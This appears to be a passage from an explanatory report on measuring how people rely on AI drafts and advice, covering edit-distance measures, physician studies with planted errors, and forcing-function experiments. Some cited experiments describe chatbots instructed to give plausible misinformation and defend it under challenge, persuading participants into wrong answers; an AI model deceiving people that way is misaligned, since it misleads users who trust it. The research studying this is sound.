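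Average agreement can hide errors that are more common in some kinds of trace. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) found that correctly coded transcripts were on average 41 to 92 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than incorrectly coded ones, although the pattern sometimes reversed for one theme. If careful readers talk longer, a coder that makes more mistakes on long transcripts will misjudge careful readers most often. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for short and long transcripts, and for sound and unsound arguments.

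Testing a coder on artificial transcripts would probably make it look better than it is. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compared 630 remarks by ten chemistry students with remarks that GPT-4.1 produced when told to act as a novice. The model's remarks were longer and more coherent, especially when it had more context. Where a student had said only "Two atoms", the model produced a step-by-step solution. Real readers mutter, break off and leave the important part unsaid, and a coder's scores don't mean much unless it can handle such remarks.

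## Edits to AI drafts

People often ask an AI to draft a letter, memo or summary, which they can edit before anyone else sees it. These edits are a convenient trace because people make them as part of the work, whereas researchers have to ask people to think aloud. Software can recover the edits by comparing the draft with the final text. A person who corrects a false statement in a draft has evidently judged that statement. But people also edit for many other reasons, and most measures of editing count words without regard to meaning.

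### Measuring edits and authorship

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The council officer changed "will prevent" to "should prevent" in the AI's memo. The distance is 1 if the analyst counts words and 5 if the analyst counts characters, because turning "will" into "should" takes three substitutions and two insertions.

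For longer texts, a program builds the answer up from shorter pieces. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the final text. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and otherwise

D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1 and D(i − 1, j − 1) + c,

where c is 0 if word i of the draft is the same as word j of the final text, and 1 if it isn't. The three options are deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. Analysts often divide the result by the length of the longer text, which makes the officer's edit 1/300 of a 300-word memo.

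Edit distance doesn't measure how the writer got from one text to the other. If a writer deletes a paragraph, thinks for five minutes and puts it back, the distance is zero. Moving a 20-word sentence to another paragraph can add 40 to the distance, for 20 deletions and 20 insertions, although the sentence hasn't changed.

A fuller record comes from editing software that logs every insertion and deletion in order and marks whether the text came from the keyboard or the AI. CoAuthor, a large collection of people's writing sessions with the language model GPT-3, is a well-known example. If the AI inserts 400 characters, and the writer deletes 100 of them and types 200 more, the AI's share of the final text is 300/500, or 60%. But if the writer retypes the AI's sentence by hand, all of it counts as the writer's.

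An even simpler measure is acceptance rate, the share of the AI's drafts or suggestions that a person uses. It usually doesn't measure how much of each one they kept.

All these measures compare words, but a writer can completely reword an argument without changing it. Suppose the AI writes that injuries fell by 18% after the town lowered its speed limit, so the limit caused the fall. A writer might turn this into "Slower traffic has clearly spared nearly a fifth of last year's casualties." The two sentences share hardly any words, but the second makes the same causal claim on the same evidence. Conversely, adding "not" to a sentence keeps every word and reverses the claim. To measure overlap of arguments, someone has to list the arguments in both texts and count the ones they share.

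### One word or forty

Consider a draft that argues "If P, then Q; Q; therefore P." This is a well-known fallacy, because Q may be true for some other reason. The speed-limit version might read:

"Injuries will fall if the lower limit works. Injuries fell. So the lower limit works."

Inserting "only" before "if" makes the argument valid. The first premise then has the form "Only if P, Q", which means that Q cannot be true without P. Since injuries fell, the lower limit must work. Restyling 40 words in the surrounding paragraphs would produce a much larger edit distance but leave the argument invalid.

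| Edit | Distance in words | Changes the flawed step? | Argument afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "only" before "if" | 1 | Yes | Valid, but the first premise may be false |
| Change "works" to "may work" in the conclusion | 2 | Yes | The conclusion no longer claims too much |
| Change "So" to "Therefore" | 1 | Yes, in wording | Still invalid |
| Restyle 40 words elsewhere | 40 | No | Still invalid |

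The size of an edit therefore doesn't determine its relevance to the flaw. Softening the officer's conclusion is a better repair than inserting "only", which still leaves the argument unsound because injuries also fell in towns that kept the old limit.

A more useful score counts only edits that touch the seeded flaw:

flaw editing = share of unsound drafts in which the person edits the flawed step − share of sound drafts in which they edit the same step.

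Each unsound draft should have a matched sound version. For the officer's memo, this could be the same memo with a county report in which injuries in neighbouring towns did not fall. A person who edits the causal step in 12 of 20 unsound drafts and 2 of 20 sound ones scores 60% − 10%, or 50 points. Someone who rewrites every draft completely scores 100% − 100%, or zero.

Before anyone edits the drafts, two people should mark the flawed step, including the conclusion that depends on it. They should also agree on which additions count, since a writer can address the flaw by adding a sentence about the neighbouring towns at the end. A stricter version counts only edits that fix the step, so changing "So" to "Therefore" would not count. The officer would score zero on either version, because she softened the prediction about future injuries but left the causal claim unchanged.

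### Planted errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation close to this design, in which 20 primary-care physicians used AI drafts to answer 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and 35–45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average. All but one sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics.

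If the percentages are the range across the four drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited. Another four to eight must have edited it but left the error in (13 − 9 = 4 and 15 − 7 = 8), and only five to seven corrected the error. So about half of the physicians who edited an erroneous draft corrected its error.

An unedited draft with a known error is strong evidence that the physician missed the error, because a physician who noticed it would be unlikely to send the draft unchanged. An edited draft is much weaker evidence of good judgment, because the physician may be sceptical of AI drafts in general. Ruling that out would also require knowing how often the same physicians changed correct medical advice in the other 14 drafts.

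### How much doctors keep

Field studies give a different impression of how much physicians edit. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live hospital systems, overall use of the drafts ranged from 12% to 20%, and in one study it later rose to 36%. Clinicians in that study used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports about 20% use in a study of more than 55,000 patient messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them.

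The edit rates from practice don't show that clinicians catch more errors there than in the simulation. In practice, clinicians choose which drafts to use and probably discard the worst ones before editing. Nobody planted errors in the drafts they edited, so the edit rates include changes of every kind.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who answered 919 messages over 16 weeks. For each message, the clinician saw a GPT-4 draft and chose whether to start from it or from a blank page. Clinicians chose the draft 529 times (58%). The researchers compared each draft with the reply using two scores. ROUGE-1 is meant to measure the share of the draft's words that appear in the reply, and BLEU-1 the share of the reply's words that appear in the draft.

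Of the 919 replies, 529 (58%) began from a draft, but the researchers found that only 227 (25%) used more than 10% of it. The 58% acceptance rate therefore makes the drafts look much more influential than they were. In those 227 replies, the median ROUGE-1 score was 86%, compared with 16% for replies that began from a blank page. Some of that 16% is wording that two messages about the same complaint would share anyway.

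However, the 10% cut-off is doubtful. It is based on BLEU-1, but the 302 replies below it had a median ROUGE-1 score of 58%. These replies were typically shorter than the drafts, so those that contained more than half of the draft's words could hardly have a word match below 10%. The BLEU-1 scores may therefore measure something stricter than single shared words, in which case clinicians kept more of those drafts than the cut-off suggests.

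One published reply combines different kinds of edit. A patient with norovirus had asked about a stool test, and the AI draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The physician changed this to four weeks, explained what might follow from a high result, and added sympathy and good wishes. The change from three weeks to four looks most like a correction, but a word count gives it less weight than the added "Get well soon!"

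Many of clinicians' edits have little to do with errors. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they said they edited draft clinic notes to remove informal wording, use standard medical terms and cut repetition. One said that a note "shouldn't read like a transcript". *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* criticises text-similarity scores because they give one total for a whole note without showing what content changed.

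Editing habits also vary widely between people. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the AI-written words in 960 notes and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. But individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and ear, nose and throat specialists changed about four times as much as family doctors (medians of 34.4% and 8.3%). A raw edit rate could easily reflect a specialty's conventions or a physician's taste in prose more than the care the physician took.

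Heavy editing can also be a sign of a bad draft. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) found that language models were particularly poor at asking patients for further information, so clinicians may have to add the questions themselves. Dartmouth's news report on the research, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), adds that errors and unnecessary details can leave physicians with more editing. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, points out that missing content is harder to notice than a wrong statement because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Someone can edit every sentence of a draft without noticing that it should have asked about allergies.

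Time also does not distinguish careful editors from the rest. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians spent a median of 74 seconds writing when they kept more than 10% of the draft and 100 seconds when they kept less. Those who kept less may have scrutinised the draft more closely, or may just have had more to type. Total time was about the same whether clinicians kept more than 10% of a draft or began from a blank page (153 and 157 seconds), because they spent the time saved on writing reading the draft.

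### Pasting, scrolling and hesitating

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in the whole sequence of actions that produces a text. Their 77 participants, from two universities, worked with a GPT-4 chatbot that had instructions to give plausible misinformation and to stand by it if challenged. There were three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

- Ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot's ranking was wrong.
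- Summarizing a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot altered 11 facts.
- Planning a trip to Copenhagen, with web search allowed. The chatbot gave 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices.

For the summary and trip tasks, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the person's final text. For the ranking task, it was how much worse the person did with the chatbot than without it.

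A browser extension logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolls, key presses, deletions, copies, pastes and idle periods longer than three seconds. The researchers cut each log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, starting a new window every second. They assigned every window the person's overreliance score for the whole task. A neural network converted the actions in each window into a list of 64 numbers, and a clustering program grouped windows with similar lists.

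This produced 154 clusters. Liu and colleagues kept the 54 whose average overreliance scores agreed between training and test data. In 18 of these, overreliance was significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data. They then inspected typical sequences from the clusters and described five patterns.

| Behaviour | Task | People with low overreliance | People with high overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
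| Copying and pasting | Trip | 1–3 times a minute, sometimes editing the pasted text | 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip | Scrolled and paused on the task page at the start | Did not show this pattern |
| Going back to the AI's answer | Ranking | Read it, then ranked a series of items alone | Switched pages 3–4 times in ten seconds, ranking item by item |
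| Finding and changing text | Summary | Clicked on specific places, typed and deleted | Scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long passage |
| Hesitating before a prompt | Ranking | Did not show this pattern | Paused on the task page, then typed and deleted in the chat box |

The last pattern appeared in nine people, who seem to have doubted the chatbot's ranking and then accepted it. They asked sensible questions, such as "Why are salt tablets useful?" One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues suggest that such people sensed a problem but failed to consult outside sources. This criticism seems unfair, since the ranking task didn't allow outside sources and the chatbot had instructions to defend its errors. The pattern is still a good example of people doubting an answer without identifying the error. It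 also shows how much context matters, because typing and deleting were associated with low overreliance when people edited a summary and with high overreliance when they wrote questions to the chatbot.

The strength of these associations is unclear. Liu and colleagues report which clusters differ significantly from the rest, but give no correlation between a behaviour and a person's overreliance. A 15-minute task also yields 841 one-minute windows per person, each sharing 59 seconds with the next and all assigned the same score. If the significance tests treated these windows as independent observations, the evidence is much weaker than the results suggest.

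Reading the task first was the only one of the five patterns that appeared in two tasks. The other four each appeared in one, partly because the tasks called for different actions. For example, people ranking items with checkboxes had little reason to paste paragraphs.

Liu and colleagues set aside test data, but they used it to choose which clusters to keep, so it can't independently confirm the patterns. They kept a cluster if its average scores in the test data and the rest of the data were within 0.15 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1 and did not differ significantly, which is a lenient test for a small cluster. Even so, 100 of the 154 clusters failed. They did not try the five patterns on a new group of people, and they acknowledge that they have too little data for a predictive model.

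The finding about pasting has another problem, because pasting text also copies its errors. Suppose one in four of the chatbot's details about Copenhagen is false. Someone who pastes 40 details without reading them keeps about 10 of the 20 planted errors, while someone who pastes 12 unread keeps about 3. Their overreliance scores would be 50% and 15%, although neither judged anything. To show that people who pasted less were better judges, the researchers would also have to count the correct details each person kept.

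### Shared words and shared arguments

People can also take a lot from an AI without pasting anything. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and write two pieces about it, one with an AI suggestion on screen and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer in the analytical task and a list of points in the creative task.

Welzel and Vincent used four measures of similarity to the suggestion: vocabulary, grammatical structure, meaning and sentiment. Their measure of vocabulary is the Jaccard coefficient:

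Jaccard similarity = distinct words in both texts / distinct words in either text.

As a baseline, they also calculated the similarity between the suggestion and the writing of people who had never seen it. In the analytical task, vocabulary similarity was 0.128 for people who saw the suggestion and 0.104 for people who didn't. About four-fifths of the overlap would therefore have been there anyway, because everyone was answering the same question about the same story.

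Structure and sentiment also moved towards the AI's in the analytical task, but meaning did not change significantly. In the creative task, only sentiment moved towards the AI's. A complete answer may influence writers more than a list of points, but each format was used with a different task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format from the effect of task. Welzel and Vincent had checked that the suggestions contained no errors, and they rightly call what they measured adoption rather than overreliance.

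Four students then tried an editor that showed how similar their text was to the AI's as they wrote. One described trying to make the similarity bars "go lower, like down, down". The easiest way to do that is to paraphrase, which could make a text look more independent without changing the AI's argument.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, measured overlap of words and of arguments separately. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in exchange for dropping lawsuits. They were given seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, and had either 10 or 30 minutes to reach a decision and write an essay defending it. They were randomly assigned to have access to a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of that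 time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

In the conditions with a chatbot, only 28 of 290 participants (4% to 15%, depending on the condition) pasted any of its text into their essay. Word overlap was found for 64% to 94% of participants, but this is hard to interpret without a baseline like Welzel and Vincent's, because essays based on the same seven documents will share many words anyway.

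The arguments are more informative. The researchers had a list of valid arguments supported by the documents, and a language model identified which of them appeared in each essay and in the chatbot's replies to the essay's writer. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on how trustworthy they were, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

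| | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Extra arguments not from the chatbot with 30 minutes instead of 10 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.80 | 2.10 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did better than those who didn't, but with 30 minutes they tended to do worse. The reversal is statistically clear, although none of the differences between the groups with 30 minutes is significant on its own. Given more time, people who started without the chatbot came up with about two more arguments that it hadn't given them, while people who started with it added almost none. In the early group, the chatbot closed after 10 of the 30 minutes, so people had 20 minutes alone with the documents but still added little of their own.

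Part of this could come from how the researchers counted. They didn't count an argument as the person's own if the chatbot had given it, and the more arguments a chatbot gives, the more likely it is to include one the person would have thought of alone. People who had the chatbot throughout saw an average of 6.73 valid arguments in its replies with 30 minutes, up from 3.52 with 10 minutes. But this can't explain the contrast between early and late access, because the number rose by about the same amount in both groups (from 2.72 to 4.16 and from 2.28 to 3.65), and only the late group added many arguments of their own.

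Because Zhi and colleagues assigned access at random, the experiment is good evidence that having a chatbot from the start can narrow what people write even when they copy nothing. A record of who typed each character would show that participants typed nearly all of their text. They missed other arguments, but the experiment doesn't show that they judged the chatbot's arguments badly, because only valid arguments counted and the researchers had found no misrepresentation of the documents when they tested the chatbot.

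Taking arguments from the AI sometimes improved an essay. Of the 48 people who had 30 minutes and late access to the chatbot, eight had written only arguments against the company's offer before consulting it. They then added an average of 2.22 arguments in favour, all of which also appeared in the chatbot's replies. This made their essays less one-sided but more dependent on the AI.

### Leaving a draft alone

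Leaving a draft unedited is the right response when its claims are true, its reasoning is sound, it omits nothing important, and any remaining improvements aren't worth the time. A good AI should often produce such drafts. Suppose 5 drafts in 100 are flawed. A perfect judge who doesn't care about style would edit only those 5, so their edit rate would be just five percentage points higher than that of someone who approves everything unread. If an employer required staff to edit at least a fifth of their drafts, the perfect judge would fall short, while a colleague could meet the requirement by swapping synonyms in every draft.

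Needless edits can also do harm. A writer may replace a correct figure with a wrong one, or strengthen a qualified conclusion beyond what the evidence supports. Partly for this reason, the flaw-editing score subtracts changes to the same step in sound drafts, although harmless rewording shouldn't count as much as a new error.

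## Forced pauses, first answers and incentives

Requiring people to edit a draft is a crude way to make them think. Designers have tried subtler requirements, such as making people wait for the advice or give their own answer first. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions. The council officer encountered two of them, the request for her own view and the locked accept button. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may have to complete a checklist or explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis before they act.

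Researchers use forcing functions partly to test whether more thinking makes people better at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones. People who choose to check more can differ in knowledge or care from people who choose to check less, and assigning the forced step at random keeps those differences from biasing the comparison. But a forced pause also suggests that the AI may be wrong, and people who notice this can become warier of all its answers without examining any of them.

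Forcing functions also produce traces that an ordinary log lacks, such as a first answer, a decision to keep or change that answer, a request for help, or a typed reason.

### Carbohydrates on a plate

The usual starting point is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which showed 199 people pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and so suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

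The researchers tried three forcing functions:

- On demand: the suggestion appeared only if the person clicked a button to see it.
- Update: the person made both choices alone, then saw the suggestion and could change them.
- Wait: a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

In the comparison conditions, people either saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately or had no AI. Each participant answered 12 scored questions in each condition they saw, three of them with wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues report accuracy for all questions and for those with wrong advice, so we can estimate accuracy with right advice as (12 × all − 3 × wrong) / 9.

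| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, questions where the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct, questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points and of right advice by about 5, so the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from about 8 points to 19. General scepticism alone would not produce this wider gap.

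People seem to have been somewhat selective about when to follow the AI. Simply ignoring it more often and relying on what they knew about food would also have helped when the AI was wrong. But to raise accuracy on those questions from 8% to 27% that way, they would have had to ignore the AI on about 46% of questions, since they got 49% right without it. Ignoring right advice equally often would have cut their accuracy on the other questions to about 57%, well below the estimated 67%. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded averages.

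Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the loss on right advice cancelled most of the gain on wrong advice. At these rates, forcing people to think improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people with forcing functions still did much worse than people with no AI. When the whole decision was scored, including the replacement, accuracy on these questions rose only from 3% to 9%. Acceptance of the AI's wrong suggestion fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant change.

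The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether the delay, the first answer or control over the advice matters most.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this is mixed. People who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But on average, people rated forcing functions significantly worse than advice shown immediately only on perceived complexity (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and liking were slightly lower with forcing functions, and difficulty was almost identical.

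The researchers also measured need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. Under wrong advice, forcing functions raised accuracy on the whole decision from 2% to 11% for high scorers and from 3% to 6% for low scorers. Only the high scorers' gain was significant. For the choice of ingredient alone, the gains were similar, at 21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers. Significance in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ, and Buçinca and colleagues report no direct test of the difference.

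High scorers also had more room to improve. When advice appeared immediately, they accepted 77% of the AI's wrong choices, compared with 50% for low scorers, who more often made some other mistake. Enjoying thinking evidently did not protect people from bad advice. High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing functions significantly less than immediate advice, while low scorers' ratings did not fall significantly.

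### Scoring a first answer

In the update design, the log records what the person thought before the advice appeared. Suppose the AI contradicts people's first answers 200 times. In 100 cases the person was right and the advice is wrong, and in the other 100 the advice is a right correction. These invented figures compare final answers with and without a compulsory pause:

| | No pause | Pause |
|---|---|---|
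| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Adopted a right correction | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Gap between adopting right and wrong advice | 30 points | 30 points |
| Right final answers | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 |

The pause made people resist more wrong advice, but they also refused more right corrections, so discrimination barely improved (d′ rose from 0.78 to 0.84). Measuring only resistance to wrong advice would therefore make the pause look like a success. The simplest explanation is that the pause made people stick to their first answers. With an AI good enough that nine in ten of its contradictions were right corrections, the pause would lower the share of right final answers from 61% to 53%.

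Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, use similar scores, which leave out every case where the advice matches the first answer:

- relative LLM reliance = share of right advice that the person adopts;
- relative self-reliance = share of wrong advice that the person declines;
- appropriate reliance ratio = relative LLM reliance / (1 − relative self-reliance).

A ratio of 1 means people adopt right and wrong advice equally often, and higher values are supposed to be better. But the ratio can rise just because people become warier of all advice. In the invented example, it goes from 60/30 = 2 to 50/20 = 2.5. Someone who adopted 5% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice would score 5 while barely benefiting from the AI. The difference between the two rates is a safer measure, and both rates should appear beside it.

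Relative self-reliance has a separate weakness. It gives credit for declining wrong advice even when the person's own answer was also wrong, which happens often when a question has several options. The invented example avoids this by counting only correct first answers.

First answers are harder to interpret when the AI supplies an argument. Before the officer saw the argument, she could only give a view on its conclusion, that the town should extend the lower limit. If she later switched, that would show that the argument had persuaded her, but a bad argument could have done so too. If she had answered "yes" at the start, she would have already agreed with the conclusion. There would have been no contradiction to score, and a flawed argument would have been left out of the data. Her actual answer, "unsure", can't count as right or wrong.

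A designer could instead ask readers what evidence would settle the question before showing them the argument. A reader who writes "injuries in similar towns" has already named the test that the argument fails. First answers also work well when the AI assesses an argument the reader has already read, because the reader's first verdict and the AI's advice then concern the same reasoning.

### Law-school logic problems

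Bo and colleagues tested three ways of changing the AI's advice, with 400 participants. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After a first answer, they saw right or wrong advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice came in one of four forms:

- Plain: an answer with an explanation.
- Disclaimer: the same text, plus a reminder to verify the information.
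- Highlighting: the same text, with red shading on words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- Implicit answer: an argument for one option that never states which option it supports.

Only the implicit answer is strictly a forcing function, because people have to work out what the AI is recommending. But everyone, including the plain-advice group, completed a forced step by giving a first answer. The experiment measures what each change adds to that step.

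These are the LSAT results for advice that contradicted the first answer:

| | Plain | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Adopted wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Gap | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Highlighting reduced the use of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, so most of its effect looks like general scepticism. The implicit answer reduced them by 19 and 8 points, which is more promising, but it did not change the ratio significantly. The disclaimer did best, as people who saw it used less wrong advice and slightly more right advice, and it was the only intervention that raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04).

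This result only weakly supports disclaimers. If right and wrong advice contradicted people about equally often, each rate in the table comes from fewer than 90 answers, and the 17-point improvement in the gap has a standard error of about 10 points. The LSAT results come from only two questions. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with that for plain advice 12 times across both tasks, using three definitions of reliance for the bean estimates, and only this comparison was significant. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on everything.

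None of the changes significantly improved the ratio in the bean task. The implicit answer left out the last step of the AI's calculation, so people had to do the arithmetic themselves. This cut reliance, counted as any movement towards the advice, from 91% to 67% for helpful advice and from 85% to 57% for unhelpful advice. Some people probably decided the arithmetic wasn't worth doing.

Spending more time was also not associated with better discrimination between correct and incorrect advice. Relative to their first answer, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who saw plain advice. People who saw the implicit answer spent much longer in both tasks, and nearly twice as long in the bean task. Changes in confidence were no better as a guide to discrimination. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected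 the AI than when they made the right choice.

The payment scheme could also have affected switching. Participants could earn one bonus for a correct first answer and another for a correct final answer. As Bo and colleagues acknowledge, someone unsure between two options could give one as the first answer and the other as the final answer to improve their chance of earning at least one bonus. The log would then record a switch to the AI's answer even though the AI had not persuaded them.

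### Assumptions behind a plan

Judging a page of reasoning is very different from choosing between options. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used material closer to a page of reasoning. In their online experiment, 214 people reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and restructuring meeting minutes. For each task, participants saw the AI's step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a deliberately inserted flaw, which also appeared in the draft: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps.

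Participants rated how ready the output was, completed a forcing function, rated the output again and wrote feedback. One group chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it, from a list or in their own words. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked to proceed.

The researchers scored feedback as accurate if it identified the seeded flaw or found no fault in a plan without one. The group asked about assumptions had the highest accuracy, accepted the fewest flawed outputs and rejected the fewest sound ones. However, its accuracy and its acceptance of flawed outputs differed significantly only from those of the group asked what would happen if a step failed, and not from the control group's.

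Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for tasks and for differences between people, and its results make the finding harder to interpret. The group given the question about assumptions had the highest raw accuracy, but in the model the question lowered the odds of accurate feedback to 0.45 times those of the control group (p = 0.002). The model reverses the raw order of all four groups. It also reverses the raw difference between flawed and sound plans, giving higher accuracy for flawed ones.

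The model may be mistakenly predicting inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, which would explain all these reversals. In that case, the question about assumptions more than halved the odds of a wrong assessment. But this is a guess, and the paper describes the model as consistent with the raw results. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is better evidence that the choice of question matters than that asking any question helps.

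The two readiness ratings are another before-and-after trace. People asked about assumptions changed their rating more often than the control group, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for individual differences. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were less likely to change their rating, perhaps because they had thought more carefully the first time. A changed rating is therefore not a reliable sign of an open mind, and the measure did not capture whether the change went in the right direction.

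Asking both kinds of question also did not make people's feedback more accurate than asking only about assumptions did, although people who answered both kinds rated the questions as more helpful than people who answered one kind.

### Explanations put as questions

An AI can also ask questions instead of supplying explanations. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a task unusually close to judging arguments, in which 204 participants judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some had no help. Others had help from an AI that was always correct, and saw either its explanation of what was wrong or right or the relevant information turned into a question.

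In an example from Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you*, a statement that violent video games cause aggression is based on one player who stabbed another after losing a game. The corresponding question is whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays such games would be aggressive. The question directs the reader to the faulty step, but the reader still has to answer it.

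People who saw questions were significantly better at recognising logically flawed statements than people who saw explanations or had no help. The explanations also came from an AI that was always correct, so they should have worked about as well if pointing out the flaw were all that mattered. Having to produce the answer themselves may have made people consider the inference.

However, the main result concerns flawed statements. A question can also make a sound statement seem doubtful, so general scepticism may explain part of the result.

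According to the MIT Media Lab, where the work took place, questions also increased people's desire to verify information with other sources. This stated desire is weaker evidence of checking than a record of people opening those sources.

The design also depends on an AI that can locate the flaw. Danry and colleagues used the AI to comment on statements it had not produced. An AI that makes a bad argument may be unable to identify the right question about it. In the speed-limit case, its question might be whether an 18% fall is large enough to matter, which would direct the officer's attention to a figure that nobody disputed.

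### Rewards, feedback and a countdown

Researchers can also change how much people think without adding a question to the advice or delaying it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, changed the time available in one experiment and the rewards in another. Across three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles adapted from the cognitive reflection test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. Most had an optional GPT-4o chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

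In the first experiment, people with no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With a chatbot available, people solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The table gives the share of answers that people followed after opening the chat.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap |
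|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

A countdown is the reverse of a forced pause, so if thinking time improves discrimination, a countdown should reduce it. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers did shrink by about 11 points, but Shaw and Nave found no significant difference between the effects on the two (p = 0.10). Under the time limit, people accepted fewer right answers but about as many wrong ones, though one would expect hurried people to accept more wrong ones. Some may have opened the chat and run out of time before they could enter the answer, since Shaw and Nave counted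 every timeout as incorrect. The time limit made the puzzles harder, lowering accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, but the result is poor evidence about how people judged the chatbot's answers.

Rewards and feedback had a much clearer effect. In the third experiment, one group earned $0.20 and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. They followed fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, so general scepticism can't explain the result. The difference between the effects on right and wrong answers was highly significant, and d′ rose from 0.31 to 1.22.

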